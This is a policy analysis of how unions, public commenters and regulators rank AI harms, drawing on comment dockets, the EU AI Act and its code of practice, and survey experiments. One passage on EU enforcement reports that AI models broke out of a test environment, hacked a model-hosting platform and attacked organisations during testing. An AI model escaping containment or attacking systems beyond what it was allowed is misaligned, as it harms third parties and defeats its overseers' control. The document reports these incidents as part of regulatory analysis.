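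Monitoring at work is usually a mandatory subject of bargaining. In 1997, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. A decision to adopt a new technology is harder to classify. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company didn't have to negotiate over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it did have to negotiate over the effects on workers. An employer can argue by analogy that it has to negotiate over how an AI system affects workers, but not over the decision to buy it.

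The Kaiser unions asked for a say from inception to try to influence the decision itself. Kochan and colleagues note that Kaiser and its unions had already shown they were willing to go beyond the mandatory subjects of bargaining. But their partnership is 29 years old, and few unions have anything like it.

If a hospital's nurses were most afraid that someone would use AI to engineer a pandemic, they could demand protective equipment, which concerns their own safety at work. They could also ask the hospital to buy AI only from developers that test their models for biological risks, but the hospital could probably refuse to negotiate over that. Even if it agreed, losing one customer would hardly change what a developer built. Staff at an AI company would be closer to the source of the danger, but their employer could argue that choosing what to build is a business decision at the core of management's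 role.

The Hollywood talks suggest another reason contracts would contain almost nothing about catastrophic outcomes, whether or not union members feared them. If studios won't set a price for synthetic actors because they haven't used any yet, employers are unlikely to write rules for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What unions ask of lawmakers

Unions don't face these limits when they lobby lawmakers. If these limits alone explain why contracts leave out catastrophic outcomes, those outcomes should appear in unions' legislative programmes.

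Unions also raise some harms that contracts can't easily deal with. The AFL-CIO, for example, objects to election deepfakes. The Writers Guild of America West has endorsed a federal bill that would require AI developers to disclose all the copyrighted works in their training data, according to its magazine, Written By. It also took part in an EU consultation on general-purpose AI. The guild's contract binds the studios, so the guild needs legislation to reach an AI company that trains on scripts without a studio's licence.

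The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute is also working with a think tank and two other groups on a series of policy proposals. The first concerns unemployment insurance, which would help people who have already lost their jobs and have no employer to bargain with. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), recommends bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and would penalise employers who retaliate against organisers.

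The labour movement puts real effort into the PRO Act. The AFL-CIO's legislative director spent more than two hours defending it against Republican lawmakers on 3 December 2026 (Gruenberg, 2026, *AFL-CIO's Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*). But support for the bill is hard to translate into a ranking of AI harms. More bargaining power would help workers with monitoring, layoffs and problems that nobody has noticed yet. It would also bring unions more members and income, and unions wanted it long before AI became a major issue.

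The AFL-CIO's eight principles largely omit catastrophic outcomes, and none is about weapons or AI that escapes human control. No employer could have stopped the federation from including these harms, so their absence is better evidence than any contract that unions give them a lower priority. It is still not conclusive, because lobbying takes staff time and political goodwill, which a federation might reasonably save for workplace problems that few others will take up.

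There is at least one exception. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and other catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. Someone who had read only the union's contracts, which set detailed rules on replicas and dubbing, would not have guessed that it supported such a bill.

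## What people tell governments in public comments

People without a union or a lobbyist can still write to the government. Before a US federal agency issues a final rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments. The comments go into the docket, the official file of a rule or inquiry, and anyone can read most dockets online.

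Agencies also open dockets before drafting anything. In a request for information, an agency asks for facts or ideas, but it has no comparable duty to answer the responses.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, most of them about a few disputes. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million, while the National Institutes of Health received 18 comments. One 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million, many of them near-identical letters from organised campaigns.

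Comments seem to affect some rules. Spangher and colleagues found that when agencies modified part of a draft, they adopted the wording of 11% of the comments on that part and paraphrased another 12%. For newly added parts, the figures were 26% and 32%. But these figures leave out the parts that agencies kept unchanged, which outnumbered the modified ones by more than six to one. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

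### The AI Action Plan inquiry

In February 2025, the US government asked the public what its new AI Action Plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited replies of up to 15 pages on any AI policy topic and listed about 20 examples, from chips and energy to privacy and intellectual property. But the government had already chosen the plan's goal, which was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens.

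People had just over five weeks to reply. NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and submissions that didn't address the request. That is about one for every 34,000 US residents.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 responses from organisations such as companies, nonprofits and universities. Those responses covered many subjects, including energy, education, technical standards and guardrails for risky uses. The IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 responses from individuals raised copyright, but it gives no exact count or method, so "nearly all" is best read as an impression.

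*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broadly similar result. It used software to identify the main topics in the responses and found that individuals had strong concerns about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with AI development. Copyright is only one of many worries that fit under AI's impact on life.

Copyright dominated the public comments, although it was not one of the seven worries in the Pew Research Center's comparison of experts and the public. One reason is that OpenAI and Google had recently asked the government for more freedom to train on copyrighted work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, more than 400 actors, musicians and other Hollywood figures signed an open letter against the companies' proposals. People often comment because they think the government is about to decide something that affects them,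 whether or not they consider it the worst harm from AI.

Campaigns also increased the number of letters. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Szymczak (2025) writes as an "everyday American" who runs a small design business, and asks for consent, a licensing market and disclosure of training data. Much of the wording matches two letters, one of them from an animation artist, that Tran and colleagues reproduce as an example of near-duplicates. NITRD's removal of duplicates evidently missed some letters of this kind. A set of 100 such letters contains far fewer than 100 independent arguments, though the letters can still be sincere, since someone may sign a template because it describes their situation well.

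Organisations can have the opposite effect on the count. RIAA's *Comments on the Request for Information* (2025) is a joint submission from ten bodies, including record companies, music publishers, SAG-AFTRA and a department of the AFL-CIO. Unions worked with some trade bodies from industries where they bargain against employers, because they had a common opponent. The ten bodies have hundreds of thousands of members, but their comment counts as one response, the same as a letter from one illustrator.

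### What the plan took up and left out

The government published its plan on 23 July 2025. The table follows the IAPP's comparison of the plan with the comments.

| Subject | Who raised it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and job training | Many organisations | Included it |
| Data centres and energy supply | Many organisations | Included it and proposed faster permits |
| Cooperation with industry and on standards | Most organisations | Included it |
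| Copyright | Nearly all individuals and numerous organisations | Left it out |
| A federal privacy law | Many organisations | Left it out |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Set no limits, but supported testing and research |
| "Woke AI" | Few organisations | Made it a top priority |

Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and represents individuals' concerns less well. That doesn't prove that companies' comments persuaded the government, which had announced its goal of AI dominance before anyone commented. Companies that shared the goal would have agreed with the plan even if nobody had read their submissions.

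Some topics may also have been omitted because the plan has no legal force, and only Congress can pass a national privacy law. This explains the omission of copyright less well, because the president discussed copyright in the speech announcing the plan and argued that enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation. The government apparently had a view and chose not to put it in the document. When the White House announced the publication of the comments in April, it had listed chips, supply chains, model development, job training and research as examples of their subjects, but not copyright.

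### Industry and civil society

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) of Harvard Kennedy School found that industry emphasised American leadership, infrastructure and light regulation, while civil society wanted accountability, protection of civil liberties and ways to get redress. Many companies wanted federal law to override state AI laws so they wouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. Civil society groups tended to welcome state laws as a way to try out different protections.

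Companies disagreed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasized speed more, while IBM and Microsoft argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation. Anthropic was unusual in calling for mandatory tests of models for dangers to national security, and Carvão and colleagues found few other companies that made safety a priority. A few companies therefore raised the risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe, such as dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons, but most wrote to the government about other issues.

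The comparison is much weaker evidence about ordinary people. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely, and none came from a private individual. Their civil society group consisted of 11 universities, advocacy groups and similar bodies, plus Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. They also used a language model to classify all 10,068 responses. In that classification, "civil society" covered 9,318 responses, including those from individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology.

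The classification contains some information about individuals. The model was supposed to assign each response two of the study's six political worldviews, but 463 responses fitted only one. Carvão and colleagues describe these responses as strongly opposing AI without offering detailed policy proposals. Many called training on creative work theft, and some also feared job losses or environmental damage. A few wanted AI development to stop altogether.

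The responses are not representative of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues call them a "representative snapshot." The respondents were self-selected, and most were worried about copyright, which is unlikely to be true of most Americans.

### How filters favour organised commenters

Researchers and officials both look for ways to narrow down large sets of public comments, because nobody can give 10,000 of them equal attention. Tran and colleagues studied what evidence people give the government about AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related dockets and narrowed them to 2,664.

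Tran and colleagues made most of the reduction by removing comments submitted as documents of less than two pages, because earlier research suggested that these rarely contain much substance. This eliminated 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total. Individuals had written 8,327 of them. The rest had no identified author in the data, but most were short form letters. Tran and colleagues then removed campaign letters, supplementary attachments and files without readable text.

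This was a reasonable choice for a study of citations, which short letters seldom contain, but it would be a poor one for a study of what people fear. A photographer can explain in three sentences that a regular client now uses an image generator. Carvão and colleagues likewise discarded 485 responses as vague, off-topic or unserious, including one that expressed a clear opinion about AI policy, with little argument, by asking the government to bring data centres to Utah.

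Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare how many sources each type of commenter cited in the remaining comments. To predict a count, the model multiplies the number of citations in a typical business comment by a ratio for the type of commenter and a factor for the comment's length. The last column shows the predicted count for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | Predicted citations |
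|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the bottom four groups could be due to chance. Their lead over businesses is more reliable, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources. Companies may leave legal arguments to their associations, and they can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony to Congress.

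Individuals cited the fewest sources, even though the two-page rule had removed most of them and left only those who wrote at length. The number of citations doesn't measure whether a comment is true. Someone who has lost work to an AI system may have only their own account to cite. An organisation's sources aren't necessarily independent either, because some commenters cited their own organisation's work. 38 commenters made 55% of these self-citations.

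Agencies seem to prefer comments similar to those the researchers' filter kept. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. They also cite research that found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence. A worker who comments only once has to guess what officials find useful, whereas an organisation can pay someone to learn this and write the comment. As a result, affected groups may write most of the comments in a docket but very few of those that officials consider useful.

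AI may change this in two ways. People can now use a chatbot to turn a paragraph into several pages with citations, so length is a worse sign of effort or knowledge than it used to be. Agencies are also using AI to help analyse comments, and at least seven have told the government that they do, according to Spangher and colleagues. When Spangher's team had language models write comments on proposed rules, most models' comments agreed more with those from government and industry than with anyone else's, and least with those from labour unions. The widest gap was between agreement with 68% of the claims made by government bodies and 26% of those made by unions. The test didn't cover summarising comments, but an agency that relies on AI summaries would be wise to check whether they include unions' points.

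### A different question brings out different people

The individuals who commented on the AI Action Plan mostly wanted more control over what AI companies do. A very different group had responded to another US inquiry a year earlier. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters say these models spread the benefits of AI and let outsiders study it. Critics worry that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copies.

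In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) report that 241 of the 326 comments came from individuals, 81 of them anonymous. The anonymous commenters strongly supported open models. Some gave an occupation, such as artist or systems engineer, but little is known about them beyond their opinions. Aaronson and Moreno think the inquiry mainly attracted people with a stake in the dispute over open models. If so, people classed as individuals in different dockets may have little in common except that they weren't writing for an organisation.

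The format of the inquiry probably mattered too. It had nine main questions and 52 further ones, and most people answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno compare the inquiry with consultations in Australia and Colombia.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open-weight models | National plan for ethical AI |
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
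| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |

(Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so an academic who wrote in a personal capacity would still have counted as an academic.)

Australia received the most responses despite having the smallest population of the three. Its government allowed more time and held roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that news about Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people who had received welfare payments, may also have encouraged people to write in. A public inquiry published its findings on the scheme while the consultation was open. OpenAI's and Google's proposals seem to have encouraged American artists in the same way.

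Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments really responded to public comments. They found no account of how the US comments had shaped the final report. The title of Aaronson (2025), *Talking to a Brick Wall*, refers to the same complaint. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure as the draft. The Colombian ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan didn't indicate where.

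The verdict seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government published a response that matched concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails, which commenters had asked for. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this but don't think it amounts to changing policy.

### The UK consultation on copyright

The British government can more plausibly claim to have changed its mind. From December 2024 to February 2025, it consulted on whether AI companies should need permission to train on copyrighted work, offering four options and saying which it preferred. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results for the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form.

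| Option | Support |
|---|---:|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let companies train on works unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let companies train on works with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

About 80 officials read the responses, after the government promised not to use AI for the job. More than 3,000 responses were based on templates that campaigners had distributed, but these don't explain the high support for compulsory licences. Even if 3,000 template responses all came through the online form and all supported compulsory licences, removing them would lower that support only from 88% to about 83%.

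Who took part had a bigger influence. Many responses came from individual creators and the creative industries, whereas most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions. In the 2023 poll of the general public that O'Donovan and colleagues cited, only 49% supported a permission rule, even with "don't know" answers excluded.

A little algebra shows how easily a gap like this can arise. Suppose a share p of the population holds a view, and people who hold it are k times as likely to comment as everyone else. Their share of the comments will be

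s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for k gives

k = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

In the UK consultation, 88% chose compulsory licences and 10.5% chose something else, a ratio of about 8.4. In the poll, the ratio was 49 to 51, or 0.96. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a k of about 9, which is only a rough figure because the two questions were worded differently. A difference of that size would not be surprising, because only about one UK resident in 6,000 responded, and a novelist is surely more than nine times as likely as a plumber to answer a consultation about copyright.

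By the same formula, if 10% of people hold a view and are 50 times as likely to comment as everyone else, they will write 85% of the comments. Without an independent estimate of k, a view's share of the comments is almost no evidence of its share of the population.

The responses were still useful because they gave reasons for people's views. Creators explained why they thought an opt-out would be impractical, and some people in AI and research objected to it because other countries had looser rules. The Society of Authors argued that the consultation was creating uncertainty that hurt the market for licences. The government could not have learned that from a poll written before the consultation began. One well-supported comment of this kind can be more useful than thousands of votes for an option, because officials can check whether it is true.

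In March 2026, the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* said that an exception with an opt-out was no longer the UK government's preferred policy. Creators had helped to stop that proposal, but the government didn't adopt the compulsory licensing they wanted. It said it would gather more evidence before changing the law on AI training. The comments were probably not the only reason the government dropped its preference, because Parliament had also debated the issue at length and required the government to report on it.

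### Data centres and local decisions

Many organisations told the AI Action Plan inquiry that the country needed more energy infrastructure for AI. People who live near a proposed data centre tend instead to ask, at council meetings and in utility cases, about their electricity bills, whether there will be enough water, and noise from the cooling equipment.

In Tucson, Arizona, residents filled public meetings in the summer of 2025 to oppose Project Blue, a large data-centre development, mainly because of its demand for water and electricity. In August, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. As in national dockets, opponents had more reason to turn up than people who were indifferent or might have gained a little from the tax revenue. But the council had to decide on one site, so residents could see within weeks what became of their objections.

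As in union bargaining, the setting influences which harms people raise. A city council can refuse to annex land but can't regulate how a model is trained, so neighbours' silence about AI-designed weapons at a zoning meeting isn't evidence that they're unconcerned.

Utility cases are harder for residents to follow because they depend on forecasts of demand and the cost of power lines. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ruled that large new data centres served by the company AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less. The rule is meant to stop other customers from paying for equipment built for data centres that never use it. Technology companies had wanted different terms, but the stricter ones were supported by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households, including those unaware of the case.

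## What regulators and public safety institutes put first

Public bodies can act only on harms within their mandate, the tasks and powers that a law or a government gives them. Ohio's utility regulator, for example, could rule on who pays for data centres' electricity because state law gives it power over utilities, but it could not have acted on deepfakes. Public bodies' priorities are easiest to see in what they ban, investigate, fine and hire people to work on, although legislators often settled those choices years earlier.

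### Two lists in one EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school. The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

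High-risk uses rank below the banned ones and are legal but subject to strict requirements. Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which includes software that screens job applicants, monitors staff, scores borrowers, decides benefit claims, assesses evidence for the police or examines asylum applications. The harms these uses could cause are close to those that unions and welfare claimants raise.

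The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced ones must also address "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

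| | Rules for uses | Code for the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest treatment | Nine banned practices | Four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Next level | High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and benefits | Examples to consider, such as discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power |
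| Typical victim | A person who receives an unfair decision | A large part of the population |

Discrimination is a central concern in the first column and only an example in the second. To count as systemic, a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Biased hiring will often fail this test because an old, cheap model can also reject job applicants unfairly. Help with designing a weapon may pass, since it may come only from the newest models. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, disputes this reasoning. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

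Neither column ranks harms by expected severity. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% or €15 million. A company that sold emotion-recognition software to employers could therefore face a larger fine, relative to its turnover, than one that neglected the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon. One possible reason for the difference is that a banned practice is easier to define than an inadequate risk assessment.

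Copyright was the main subject of individuals' comments on the US AI Action Plan. It has its own chapter in the code, and that chapter isn't limited to the most advanced models. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) objects that the chapter's measures cover only data gathered by web crawlers, and not, for example, what users post on a company's own platform.

### What the EU enforces first

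The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can now restrict a model's sale. It can also demand documents, obtain access to models, fine companies and order them to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The rules on hiring, credit, policing and benefits were due to take effect on the same day, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission can already act against a developer that neglects the risk of cyberattacks, but a rejected job applicant must wait another year for the high-risk rules to apply.

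This order is poor evidence that the EU considers cyberattacks worse than unfair hiring. Parliament's stated reason for the delay was that the necessary standards and support weren't ready. National authorities, which will do much of the work on high-risk uses, weren't ready either. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance.

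The first known enforcement steps against model developers concern security and control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, explains that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

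Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. But as of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent the requests and was still assessing the replies.

The law may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Ten months before the incidents became public, Torchio and Goodger pointed out a related weakness in the code. It requires developers to give regulators a full report on a model only when they release it, but an agent can do damage before then.

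Staffing also suggests that safety is a priority, though less clearly. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in that unit. But the AI Office's staff count leaves out the national authorities that will police high-risk uses, so it can't show how the EU as a whole divides its effort.

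### How mandates shape other agendas

Other public bodies have narrower tasks, and their lists of harms are correspondingly narrower.

| Body | Harms it puts first | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers | Protect consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Italy's data protection authority | Companion chatbots' use of personal data, especially children's | Enforce privacy law |
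| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and criminal misuse | Research serious AI risks for the government |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments |

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on young users. The FTC was conducting a study, not accusing the companies of breaking the law, although it can use what it learns in later cases. The inquiry did not cover biological weapons, which are hard to describe as unfair treatment of a chatbot's user.

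In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion app, €5 million after finding that it lacked a valid legal basis for processing people's data and had no adequate age checks. A psychologist might instead worry that users become emotionally dependent on such an app. A regulator's mandate can thus determine how it describes a harm as well as which harms it pursues.

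A government can change what a safety institute puts first by changing its mandate. In February 2025 UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, without presenting evidence that bias had become less harmful. Torchio and Goodger put the institute's staff at 250 in 2025, several times the size of the EU's safety unit, even though the institute has no regulation to enforce. It has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These recruits know how the most advanced models work, but they may also bring their former employers' view of which dangers matter most.

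The International AI Safety Report is the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries back it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, in February 2026, focused on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer gave those subjects their own sections, though it kept one on the labour market. As with the UK institute, the change in scope is a simpler explanation for the missing sections than a change in the evidence. The report doesn't rank the risks or recommend policies, so the order of its chapters doesn't show what governments should do first.

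### Do regulators follow experts?

The code's four compulsory risks closely resemble the Delphi panel's top five. Both lists include weapons and cyberattacks, and the panel's "false information" overlaps with the code's category of harmful manipulation. The code's drafters can't have copied the panel, because the code came out in July 2025, two months before the panellists gave their first answers. The code may have influenced the panel, since many specialists in AI governance would have read it.

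An earlier survey is a slightly better test. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts to assess 27 ways of reducing systemic risks. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The final code contains a version of each, but developers can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The order of events fits the claim that regulators follow experts but doesn't prove it, because these safeguards were already familiar from other industries.

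Experts' views explain the omissions less well. The Delphi panel gave races between developers or states one of its highest severity scores, yet such races are not among the code's four risks, and the code lists concentrated power only as an example to consider. CDT noted that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, while the code's third draft made privacy optional and left out environmental harm. The final version mentions both, but only among the examples.

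### Do they follow industry or headlines?

The code's successive drafts are the best evidence of industry influence. The first, in November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second moved discrimination to a list of "additional" risks, and the third, in March 2025, described that list as risks for "potential consideration". Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because it no longer divides systemic risks into tiers. Their assessment seems generous, since developers must still assess four risks in every case and can decide that the others aren't systemic.

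Companies had opposed strict measures, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had privileged access to meetings and workshops. The US government also lobbied the EU. The final text dropped protections for whistleblowers but kept outside evaluations, which can burden developers. The drafters said they moved discrimination and privacy because other laws dealt with them better. Lobbying would produce the same text as this legal argument, so it's impossible to tell from the drafts alone which influenced the change. Records of which company asked for which change would help.

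The delay to the high-risk rules is more clearly consistent with industry influence. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, described it as "reducing red tape". But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. If the largest AI developers had simply got their way, they would presumably have delayed the rules that apply to them. The AI Office did, however, promise companies that signed the code a year's grace and a more lenient approach to fines.

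Headlines seem to affect when regulators act more than which harms they recognise. The code listed cyberattacks and loss of control a year before the public heard about the Hugging Face breach. The breach then gave the AI Office a specific case to investigate. Brando Benifei, who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. But officials may be investigating because the hack was serious, rather than because it was publicised. Telling which would require knowing whether they ignored equally serious incidents that the press missed.

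The ban on sexual deepfakes has a clearer sequence:

- In March 2025, civil society groups protested that the code's third draft had made measures against intimate-image abuse voluntary, in CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025).
- In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that did not include a ban.
- In January 2026, news spread that people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs.
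- Later in 2026, Parliament and the member states added the ban to the Commission's proposal.

The scandal probably sped up the ban, but campaigners had identified the harm at least nine months earlier. The FTC's inquiry also followed bad publicity. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The FTC sent its orders within a month. It may have been preparing them already, so the timing alone doesn't show that the publicity caused the inquiry.

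### Harms outside every mandate

Some harms are poorly covered because each set of rules leaves them to another. The code's drafters expected other parts of the AI Act and existing laws to deal with discrimination, but the EU then postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Until December 2027, someone rejected by a biased system must rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law. CDT had warned that a gap would remain even after the high-risk rules applied. Those rules mostly bind companies that build products such as hiring tools, and these companies may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model.

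No single regulator can address some other harms. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. An AI race between states is even harder to regulate, since an authority in Brussels or London can slow companies in its own market but not a rival government.

For affected groups, the largest gap in regulation is job loss. The Delphi panel thought that, with some mitigation, inequality and unemployment were almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report discusses the labour market but has no legal force. The AI Act's high-risk list covers software that hires, dismisses, monitors or assigns work to people, but not an employer's decision to replace them with software. The code mentions "economic security" only as an example, and the FTC's inquiry is about chatbot users. From December 2027, the Act will regulate an AI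 system that scores a call-centre worker's performance. If the employer replaces the worker with AI that answers the calls, the worker will have to rely on redundancy law and unemployment benefits, which weren't designed to control how quickly companies automate.

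## Whether attention and information explain the gap

If people worry more about lost jobs than about catastrophe only because they hear more about jobs, different news should change how they rank the two. Some critics of the debate about human extinction argue that it has this kind of effect, drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

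### What five headlines can change

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the groups saw different content in much the same tone.

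Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how significant they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February | May | June |
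|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Correcting for the number of tests matters because the study tested 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if headlines had no effect.

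The headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points, only 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms also rose slightly, so the gap between present and existential harms narrowed by only 0.10 points in February and 0.13 in June. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

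One result supports the critics. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In June, the difference was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The May drop may have been due to chance, or the British participants may have reacted differently.

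The experiments can't fully separate attention from information. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may be reminded of a danger they already knew about or may be learning about it for the first time. Participants also rated harms separately, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in February and May, but their main test of distraction uses the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one survey also doesn't approximate three years of news well.

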